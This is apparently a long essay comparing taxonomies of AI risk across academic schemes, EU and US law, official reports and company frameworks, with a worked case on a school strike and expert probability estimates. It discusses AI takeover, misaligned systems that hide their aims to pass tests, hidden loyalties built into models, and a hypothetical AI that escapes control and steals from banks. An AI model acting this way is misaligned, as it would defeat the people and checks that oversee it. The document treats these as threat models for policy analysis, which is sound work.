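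The first row also has a gap. People could knowingly give AI systems permanent control because they think the systems would govern better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Handing over control wouldn't be a takeover as long as people agreed to it, but their grandchildren might disagree and be unable to take it back.

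### Remedies and relative importance

The same remedy can help with failures that have different causes. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs and preparing emergency plans. These measures would limit the damage whether a system malfunctioned or pursued aims of its own. A pause in AI research would give people more time to prepare for takeover, coups and unemployment.

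Other remedies work against only some of the failures. Training AI systems to obey doesn't stop an attacker who gives the orders, and a pause in developing new algorithms would not remove a flaw from systems that hospitals already use. Restricting access to powerful models makes mass attacks less likely but coups easier. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as only one of many defences. That conclusion doesn't depend on their doubts about takeover, since someone who fears takeover most would still need other measures against a coup or a pandemic.

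The claim about importance is harder to settle because it depends on probabilities and values. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, 800 billion more would live in the future, and a takeover would kill everyone. Suppose also that a war has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 800 million people, but humanity would then recover. The war's expected death toll is 80 million.

If the chance of takeover is also 10%, its expected toll among people now alive is 800 million, ten times that of the war. Counting the future people who would never live makes takeover about a thousand times as bad as the war, and makes every other failure look negligible. But if the chance of takeover is 0.1%, its expected toll among living people is only 8 million, a tenth of the war's. Counting future people raises that toll to about 808 million, which again exceeds the war's.

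Someone who cares mainly about people now alive can therefore accept that takeover would be the worst single outcome and still spend most of the money on preventing war. Even when future people are counted, the result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity recovers. If the war had a 1% chance of preventing all of those 800 billion people from ever living, its expected toll would rise by 800 million, to 880 million. That is slightly more than the expected toll of a 0.1% chance of takeover, and most of the war's toll would come from the small chance that the survivors never rebuild.

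## How existing taxonomies sort the same events

To compare the death tolls of war and AI takeover, analysts must decide which deaths to count under each. If a misaligned military system started a war, one analyst might count the dead under takeover and another under war. A taxonomy, which is a set of classes with rules for assigning events to them, should prevent such disagreements, but the published taxonomies of AI risk often put the same event in different classes.

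Three sources agree on what happened in the 2010 flash crash, for example, but sort it by different features. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) treats it as harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. Chin uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compares it to a "flash war" between automated armies, which it lists under the dangers of an AI race.

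### The last step and the conditions behind it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the usual division into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. People who look only at that step tend to look for remedies there too, such as punishing the culprit or hiring more careful engineers. But Europe's railways ran as intended and nobody misused them, and some historians still think they helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

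Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added structure, by which they mean the environment people act in and the incentives they face. A cause is structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Suppose twenty skiers cross a slope and each has an independent 10% chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is 88%, and stopping one skier lowers it only to 86%. If a gentler slope cut each skier's chance to 1%, the overall chance would fall to 18%.

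What looks like a technical fault can also have structural causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

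### Whether "accident" hides known dangers

The AI researcher David Krueger would not call such a death an accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that the word makes a harm sound unpredictable when the people involved knew of the danger or should have known. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests that someone malicious wanted the result. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he says, but many people would accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. His main complaint is that writers offer the two words as the only choices.

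Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied under Krueger's post that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone when applied to a product. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, even though incentives push them to be less careful.

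Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended a narrower distinction, between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does not. He thought this distinction was worth drawing because he found that newcomers who hear about AI killing everyone often assume somebody ordered it. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, two armies' AI systems could each follow orders and together wipe out humanity in the crossfire, without either army being a "bad actor".

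Rob Bensinger, who also joined the discussion, would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of the AI, because the dictator's wishes would no longer affect the outcome. That is a sensible way to describe the outcome, but it leaves out who was trying to use the AI, which matters for prevention. Denying the dictator access would have averted this disaster, but it would not stop a well-meaning laboratory from causing one through the same technical error.

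Much of this dispute is about what "accident" suggests to different readers, and a definition could settle that part. Krueger's more important point is that people can know about a danger without intending the harm, a distinction lawyers already make. A comment on an essay about structural risk lists five legal grades: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm), negligence (failing to know what one should have known) and accident (harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee). Uber's engineers were reckless if they realised that disabling the brake might kill someone, and negligent if they should have realised it but did not. The two-word scheme would usually count both cases as accidents.

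That essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), by Sam Clarke with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate class. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk. In a later comment, Clarke says that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. For example, researchers who need publications might release a language model that other people then use for disinformation. Clarke thinks it adds little to name such an event after whichever factor "mostly" caused it, because it is unclear what "mostly" means.

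Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps structural risk as a class and makes it very wide. It consists of the dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within society, including incentives, unequal power and chains of events that feed back on themselves. Kilian divides it by what comes first:

- An antecedent structural cause is a norm or pressure that exists before the AI hazard, as when a company releases an untested model because a rival is close behind.
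- An antecedent AI system cause is a technology that changes society, as when algorithms that choose what people see online make politics more polarised.
- A deleterious feedback loop has no clear beginning. China's merging of civilian and military research increased American distrust, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, and China sped up its own chip production.

Kilian admits that deciding what came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. The class also includes events that others sort elsewhere, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which is Kilian's example of an antecedent AI system cause but which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call misuse. Kilian thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If so, the label "structural" does little to distinguish them. The analysis is more useful as a perspective in Clarke's sense because it directs attention to trust,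 power and incentives, which Kilian considers fundamental forces.

### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy with a place for every societal-scale harm from AI. They borrowed the method of fault trees, in which engineers divide the possible causes of a failure by a series of yes-or-no questions. Their questions are about the people who created the AI:

1. Is a single group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for it? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
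2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, they showed wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If so, the class is state weaponisation, and otherwise it is criminal weaponisation.

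The two answers to each question cover every possibility, so every case fits into a class. Critch and Russell concede that this doesn't make a taxonomy useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be uninformative. Their taxonomy is more useful because its wilful indifference class covers the dangers that Krueger thought "accident" and "misuse" both miss. It also covers Critch's story of automated companies that slowly use up what people need, which Critch and Russell class as diffusion of responsibility.

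The tree has no separate class for AI takeover. If the makers of the system thought it was safe, the takeover counts as "worse than expected", the same class as a popular product that creates problems and solves them only for its users. If the makers foresaw the danger and went ahead, it counts as wilful indifference. Two takeovers that might look identical to the victims can therefore fall into different classes. The tree also fits some attacks poorly. A terrorist who uses a company's chatbot to make a weapon did not create the chatbot, so a literal reading of the tree's questions classifies the attack as a harm that the company failed to expect or chose to ignore.

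### Sorting by the source of danger or by the remedy

A 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorts catastrophic AI risks into four categories by where the danger comes from. Malicious use involves people who want to do harm, and an AI race involves competition between companies or states. Organisational risks come from developers with poor safety practices, and rogue AIs are systems that escape human control.

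These classes are easy to understand, but many events could belong to several. The summary puts autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberwarfare under the AI race, although the people who use them intend harm. It also cites the 737 MAX crashes there, as a warning about putting profit before safety, whereas Shah used them as a typical example of accidents. Under malicious use, it describes ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on GPT-4 in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter but achieved nothing. If it had succeeded, the result would have looked much like the work of a rogue AI.

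Google DeepMind's scheme starts from remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group pathways to harm that call for similar defences:

- In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- In a mistake, the AI causes harm directly, through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will do so. For example, it might burn out a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
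- Structural risks arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

This splits the older class of accidents into mistakes and misalignment. Testing and gradual release work well against mistakes, but a system that hides its aims might pass the tests, so misalignment needs other defences. The line between the two depends on what it means for an AI to know something, and Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count a system as knowing even if training has only given it an instinctive bias or taught it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good.

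"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but plans defences only against the first two. It treats severe harm from mistakes as much less likely, and structural risks as often requiring new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone. According to the paper, the four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

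One important gap is that these definitions have no class for cases where the developer is the attacker. Suppose the head of an AI company builds a hidden loyalty into its models and uses them to seize power. This is neither misuse nor misalignment, because neither the user nor the AI is acting against the developer's intent. The AI has not made a mistake either, and the coup is not a structural risk, because stopping one person would have prevented it. A company writing a safety plan may overlook such cases because it naturally pictures itself as the defender.

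### Two schemes for one collection of risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected existing taxonomies before making their own. Their searches and early expert consultations found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices which records were likely to be relevant, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later suggestions from experts added 31 more, for a total of 74.

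They extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these documents. To classify them, they started with an existing taxonomy and revised it until the risks fit. They did this twice, once for how a risk arises and once for what harm it does.

The causal taxonomy has three parts. It records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the result was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the AI's release. Each part also has an "other" option, for example when a risk comes from the interaction of people and AI, so there are 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

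- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the database's fourth version that December, which added nine documents and about 200 risk categories. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the same total of 74 documents as the 2026 paper, but some subdomains are numbered differently. Weapons and mass harm is 4.2 in the paper and 4.3 on the website, so anyone who cites a subdomain should give its name.

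Having two schemes prevents some confusion, but the domains still mix harms with their causes, or outcomes with hazards in the terms used for existential catastrophes. Competition between developers is a subdomain of socioeconomic harm, although it is a condition that leads to harm. A pandemic would belong under malicious actors if a terrorist used AI to start it, but under failures of AI systems if an AI started it in pursuit of its own goals, even if the same number of people died.

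The collection shows what other taxonomies tend to leave out. On average, the documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% included risks from interacting AI agents, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure how often writers mention a risk. The database doesn't record likelihood, severity or how risks interact. Slattery and colleagues also have not tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk the same way, which matters a great deal because the project is meant to give people a common language.

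### Dimensions instead of boxes

Chin describes each risk by seven features, which avoids having to choose one class:

- intent: whether someone meant the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful
- entity: whether humans, AI or both caused it
- polarity: whether one agent or several were involved
- linearity: whether it followed a direct path or involved feedback and cascades
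- reach: whether it affected only those involved or also outsiders
- order: whether it was a direct effect of AI or a consequence of an earlier effect

Six of the features have two values and the seventh, entity, has three, which gives 192 combinations. Chin applies the features to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. For example, geopolitical conflict is unintentional, non-linear and second-order, because the conflict results from the race to build AI and not directly from using it.

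The features also help identify remedies. Companies can check who their customers are if the harm is intentional, and engineers can use systems-theoretic hazard analysis if the pathway is non-linear. Mixed events are easier to describe by their features, since an event can be both unintentional and non-linear.

Not all of Chin's values are firm. Nine of the 42 entries in the summary table are "variable". The table lists gradual loss of control as competent and first-order, but the text describes it as variable on both dimensions. Chin also gives biological weapons an internalised reach, meaning that the harm stays mostly with those involved, which does not fit a pandemic well. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

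Chin's seven dimensions can still miss an important difference. The danger of a biological attack grows when too many people have access to powerful AI, while the danger of authoritarian rule grows when too few do. Yet Chin lists surveillance by an authoritarian regime among the risks with dimensions similar to those of biological weapons, because in both cases people intentionally use a capable system.

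### The strike on a school in Minab

The war between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how much these choices matter. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the AI-enabled Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. This death toll is far below any threshold for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but the schemes should be able to classify a smaller disaster of the same kind.

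The cause of the strike has not been established, though the deaths and the use of Maven in the war have. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

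Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

These statements don't necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed while officers trust it more than they should, and a human can make the final decision without checking it properly. The pace of the campaign doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, because the time available for each one depends on how many teams were working. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single team would have had 86 seconds for each target, while fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes.

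To allow comparison, the table assumes that the press reports are right, that nobody meant to hit a school, and that Maven proposed the target.

| Scheme | Likely label | What the label records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | The AI's output led to unintended harm, and pressure for speed may have contributed | Whether anyone knew of the danger |
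| Critch and Russell | State weaponisation | A state used AI made for war | That the school was hit by mistake |
| CAIS | AI race, which includes military AI | Military competition encourages automation | Failed checks within the armed forces |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | The AI did not know that it was proposing a school | What the officers knew |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human-AI interaction, unintentional, after release | People and software both contributed | The difference between bad luck and ignored warnings |
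| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Weapons and mass harm; overreliance | Both the weapon and the misplaced trust | The outdated intelligence |
| Chin | Unintentional failure by humans and AI that harmed outsiders | Several features of the event at once | The ignored warnings |

If an officer had known that the building was a school and ordered the strike anyway, the cause in Slattery and colleagues' scheme would change to human and intentional. Critch and Russell's label would stay the same, because it depends on who made the AI and for what purpose. An analyst can therefore apply it before an inquiry has finished, but would learn little from it about what went wrong. It also applies only if AI contributed to the harm and the harm was societal in scale, and both are open to question here.

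If instead Palantir is right and the error was entirely human, the strike would not be an AI failure under most of these schemes. Clarke, however, has a class for risks that AI helps to cause even though the immediate cause has nothing to do with AI. The strike could belong there if AI found other targets so quickly that the people checking this one had too little time. Kilian describes a related danger in intelligence work, that analysts will defer to outputs they cannot inspect and mistake "speed and scale for accuracy". Either mechanism would fit the press reports, but that does not show that either occurred in Minab.

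None of the labels in the table records the ignored warnings, although these may matter most for preventing another such strike. Fixing the software would not stop warnings from being ignored, and the right remedy depends on whether the warnings reached the officers who approved the target. If they did, those officers were reckless in the legal sense, and commanders could discipline them or require a second approval. If they did not, the officers may have acted reasonably on what they knew, and the armed forces would need a better way to pass warnings on.

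## What laws, official reports and company frameworks include and leave out

Employees have to test for the risks listed in a law or their company's safety policy, and may ignore the rest. Academic taxonomies impose no such obligation. The lists in laws and company policies are much shorter than the academic ones, and most centre on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Two kinds of risk in the EU Code

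The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can show they comply by following a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines.

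Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the full text. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must treat as systemic risks of its model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
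- Harmful manipulation: the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Appendix 1.1 has a weaker status. It lists five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and gives a dozen examples, including major accidents, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and non-human welfare. A company must draw on these examples when it lists possible risks. It then decides which risks on its list are systemic for its model, and may conclude that none are.

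The company might not identify concentration of power as a systemic risk at that point. If it does, nearly the same duties apply as for biological weapons. The company must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable levels of danger based on the model's abilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

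The main difference is therefore that the Code's drafters decided that the four specified risks count, while the company decides whether any other risk does. Each risk the company adds means more work for it, so it has an obvious interest in adding few. It must describe its selection process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This requirement gives some protection against careless omissions.

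In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected to this division in the third draft of the Code, which listed some risks separately and only "for potential consideration". They pointed out that an earlier international scientific report on AI safety had treated risks to fundamental rights as part of the subject. The final wording is somewhat firmer, since companies now commit to drawing on the examples.

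A systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. A slow risk can qualify, because speed strengthens the case but is not required. The first condition is harder to meet. If ten power companies relied on the same cheap, outdated model, a flaw in it could black out a country, but the risk would not be specific to advanced abilities.

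Zacherl's copy lists several mechanisms from earlier sections as sources of risk instead of as risks. They include collusion and conflict between AI systems, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse a model, which correspond to N and q in the formula for mass attacks. Signatories must also check training data for tampering and protect unreleased models against insiders, who under the Code include senior management. This could help expose a hidden loyalty, although a chief executive who ordered one would be in charge of the people doing the checking.

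### "Catastrophic risk" in American law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". For example, developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations) that have annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks and summarise their assessments when they release a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

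- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

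The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York and California use the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as loss of property.

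Congress has not passed a comparable law. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the words "single incident" and New York's rule on shares. It adds cyber weapons to the part about weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with any help that is not publicly available. Its sponsors have since revised the bill, so the definition may change.

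Two other federal proposals could reach further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026) would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the news site Transformer. The other, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. This liability could cover accidents, and the limits on speed could restrain a race.

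### What the definition excludes

The state laws' threshold of 50 victims is far below the several million deaths that Chin requires, so many events that would not threaten a civilisation count as catastrophic under them. Yet the laws exclude most of the failures that could threaten one, and each condition excludes different failures.

The thresholds for deaths and damage exclude a bloodless coup, even if the new regime is permanent. They also exclude the milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which people live comfortably.

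The single-incident wording excludes harm that accumulates over separate incidents. Suppose a model escapes its owner's control and steals $10 million from each of 200 banks over several years. The total is $2 billion, but if a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold.

Of the definition's requirements, the list of what the model must do probably excludes the most catastrophes. The list includes murder but not manslaughter, so deaths from an ordinary fault would probably not qualify unless the model had also evaded someone's control. A flaw that disabled every hospital in California could kill thousands of people without meeting the definition. A criminal who closely directs a model during a cyberattack is arguably providing human oversight, so that attack might not qualify in California or New York. The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by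 adding cyber weapons.

Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not be enough to cover every harm that builds up over time. Suppose a health chatbot's bad advice kills one person a week. After ten years about 520 people would have died, but their deaths still wouldn't count, because giving bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct.

The EU Code covers this example better because its reporting rules are broader than its list of specified risks. A signatory must report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in even one death, and must also report relevant patterns it finds in its monitoring. California requires reports of some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures one person, but a chatbot that gives bad advice is not out of control in that sense.

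The Minab school strike would probably fall outside the American definition too, even if an inquiry found that an AI model had materially contributed. The strike meets the definition's threshold of more than 50 people killed in a single incident. But Anthropic's chief executive says the practice is for a human to make the final decision, and if that happened here, the model was not acting without oversight. If the strike was lawful, the exclusion for the federal government would also apply.

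A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with a clause covering other grave harms of comparable severity. Such a clause can cover disasters that nobody has foreseen, but companies cannot easily tell in advance what they must do to comply with it.

Legislators can amend definitions without a regular review, but regular reviews make amendments more likely. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend changes every year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk" in that review. In New York, a new office will publish a yearly report from 2028 in which it can suggest changes to any part of the state's law. The EU's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

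### Official reports

Reports create no legal duties, but governments use them to decide which dangers to study. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 limits itself to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and sorts them into three groups:

- Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
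- Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The last group comes closest to gradual disempowerment. But the report's discussion of autonomy is mostly about individuals, such as whether people who rely on AI stop thinking critically. Citizens could keep thinking critically and still lose their influence over the state. The 2025 edition also had a heading for market concentration and "single points of failure", which matched the danger of many services depending on one flawed model, but the 2026 edition has no such heading.

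Several official lists deliberately leave out war. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, excludes military uses from its report of November 2026. When the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, it confined the panel to non-military matters. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

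Each exclusion has a practical reason, since governments might refuse to join a body that examined their weapons. But together the exclusions leave the danger of an AI-driven nuclear crisis to arms control.

### Company frameworks

AI companies also publish frameworks that state which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They revise these frameworks often, and the versions compared here date from 2025.

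OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives unusually clear criteria. The company closely tracks an ability if the harm it could lead to meets five conditions:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would cause it.
- It is measurable, meaning that tests of the model can indicate how close the danger is.
- It is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
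- It is new, meaning that the technology of 2021 could not have produced it.
- It is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three categories met the criteria for tracking in OpenAI's 2025 framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The 2023 version had also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation because it signed the EU Code.

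Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 starts from foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and listed cyberattacks for further investigation. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes.

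The requirement to measure danger by testing a model excludes many dangers that depend on who controls the model and how much people rely on it. The same model could be harmless in one country and disastrous in another. A test can show whether a model knows how to make a virus more infectious, but not whether the head of the company plans a coup, how many hospitals would have no manual fallback if the model failed, or whether voters still matter to their government.

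Automated AI research harms nobody by itself, but it is a hazard because it could lead to an AI takeover or a coup. Its inclusion in company frameworks shows that companies do list a danger with uncertain outcomes when they can measure the ability behind it.

### The lists compared

The table compares these lists with the failures described earlier. "US definition" means the one in the two state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. "Companies" means the three 2025 frameworks.

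| Failure | EU Code | US definition | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Specified, as loss of control | Included if the model evades control | Included, as loss of control | Partly, mainly through automated research |
| Shared fault that disables vital services | Example to consider | Mostly excluded | Partly, under reliability | Not included |
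| Accident caused by interacting agents | Source of risk | Mostly excluded | Partly, under reliability | Not included |
| Nuclear war from fear or a false alarm | Not named | Excluded | No heading | Not included |
| Mass attack | Specified | Included, with gaps for cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Seizure of power by people | Example to consider | Mostly excluded | No heading | Not included |
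| Gradual disempowerment | Partly, through examples | Excluded | Partly, under jobs and autonomy | Not included |
| Harms that make one another worse | Feature that strengthens the case | Excluded | No heading | Not included |
| Lock-in of mistaken values | Only irreversibility, as a feature | Excluded | No heading | Not included |
| Vast suffering of digital minds | Perhaps, under non-human welfare | Excluded | No heading | Not included |
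| Contented future that falls far short | Not named | Excluded | No heading | Not included |

Some entries are matters of judgement. For example, the Code doesn't define "non-human welfare", and its drafters may have had only animals in mind. Other laws may cover failures that these lists omit, as safety rules for hospitals and power grids partly do. Still, only AI takeover and mass attacks are clearly included in every column, though the companies cover takeover indirectly.

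### The case for short lists

A company can test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the safeguards fail. It can do little about distrust between two governments, so a law that held AI developers responsible for that distrust would probably add a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

Each added risk also takes time to evaluate. The EU Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. At that rate, one team would need 80 business days for the four specified risks. If the dozen examples in Appendix 1.1 were all systemic too, it would need 320, more than a working year. Yet companies usually have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They could hire more teams, but people with the right expertise are scarce, so assigning some to study a model's effect on economic security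 leaves fewer to study whether it can help start a pandemic.

A definition of catastrophic risk also doesn't have to cover every harm. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this draft included a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Such a rule could provide evidence about one part of gradual disempowerment without requiring every developer to test for it.

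This defence is convincing about what a developer should test, but it is a weaker reason to leave a failure off every list, because a failure nobody is responsible for is likely to go unmanaged. Another law or agency may deal with it, but someone has to check that one does. Neglect also becomes more likely when other governments copy a short list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's safety chapter may shape expectations well beyond Europe.

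A narrow definition can also hide evidence that it is too narrow. If companies report only incidents that fit the definition, regulators will see few signs of other failures and may conclude that there is no problem. Wider reporting rules, such as the EU Code's rule about single deaths, would help without requiring new tests for every model. But they would not reveal a slow loss of human influence, which might injure nobody and would have to be measured separately.

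Difficulty of testing is also not a decisive reason to leave a risk out. For risks other than the four it specifies, the Code lets a company use other criteria when measurable levels are unsuitable. For concentration of power, a company could ask how many people can change a model's training without anyone else's approval. An auditor could check the answer quickly, and would learn more about the risk of a coup from it than from testing the model's abilities.

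Responsibility is hardest to assign when a failure involves several organisations. If agents from two companies each pass their own developer's tests and then fail together in a hospital, neither developer has a clear duty under these lists to test them together. The hospital may be the only organisation able to do so, and it may not know how either agent works.

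## How likely experts think each kind of failure is

A short list of risks is easier to defend if the failures it leaves out are unlikely. Most expert surveys cannot show whether they are, because they cover how dangerous AI is overall rather than which danger is greatest. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 24 separate risks from Slattery and colleagues' repository.

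### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, power failures across several countries, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The reported probability of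 catastrophe is the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The table shows some of the main results, with 95% intervals for the five risks with the highest average severity. The figure for AI misalignment is calculated from its 8-point fall to 9% with mitigation. The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

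| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
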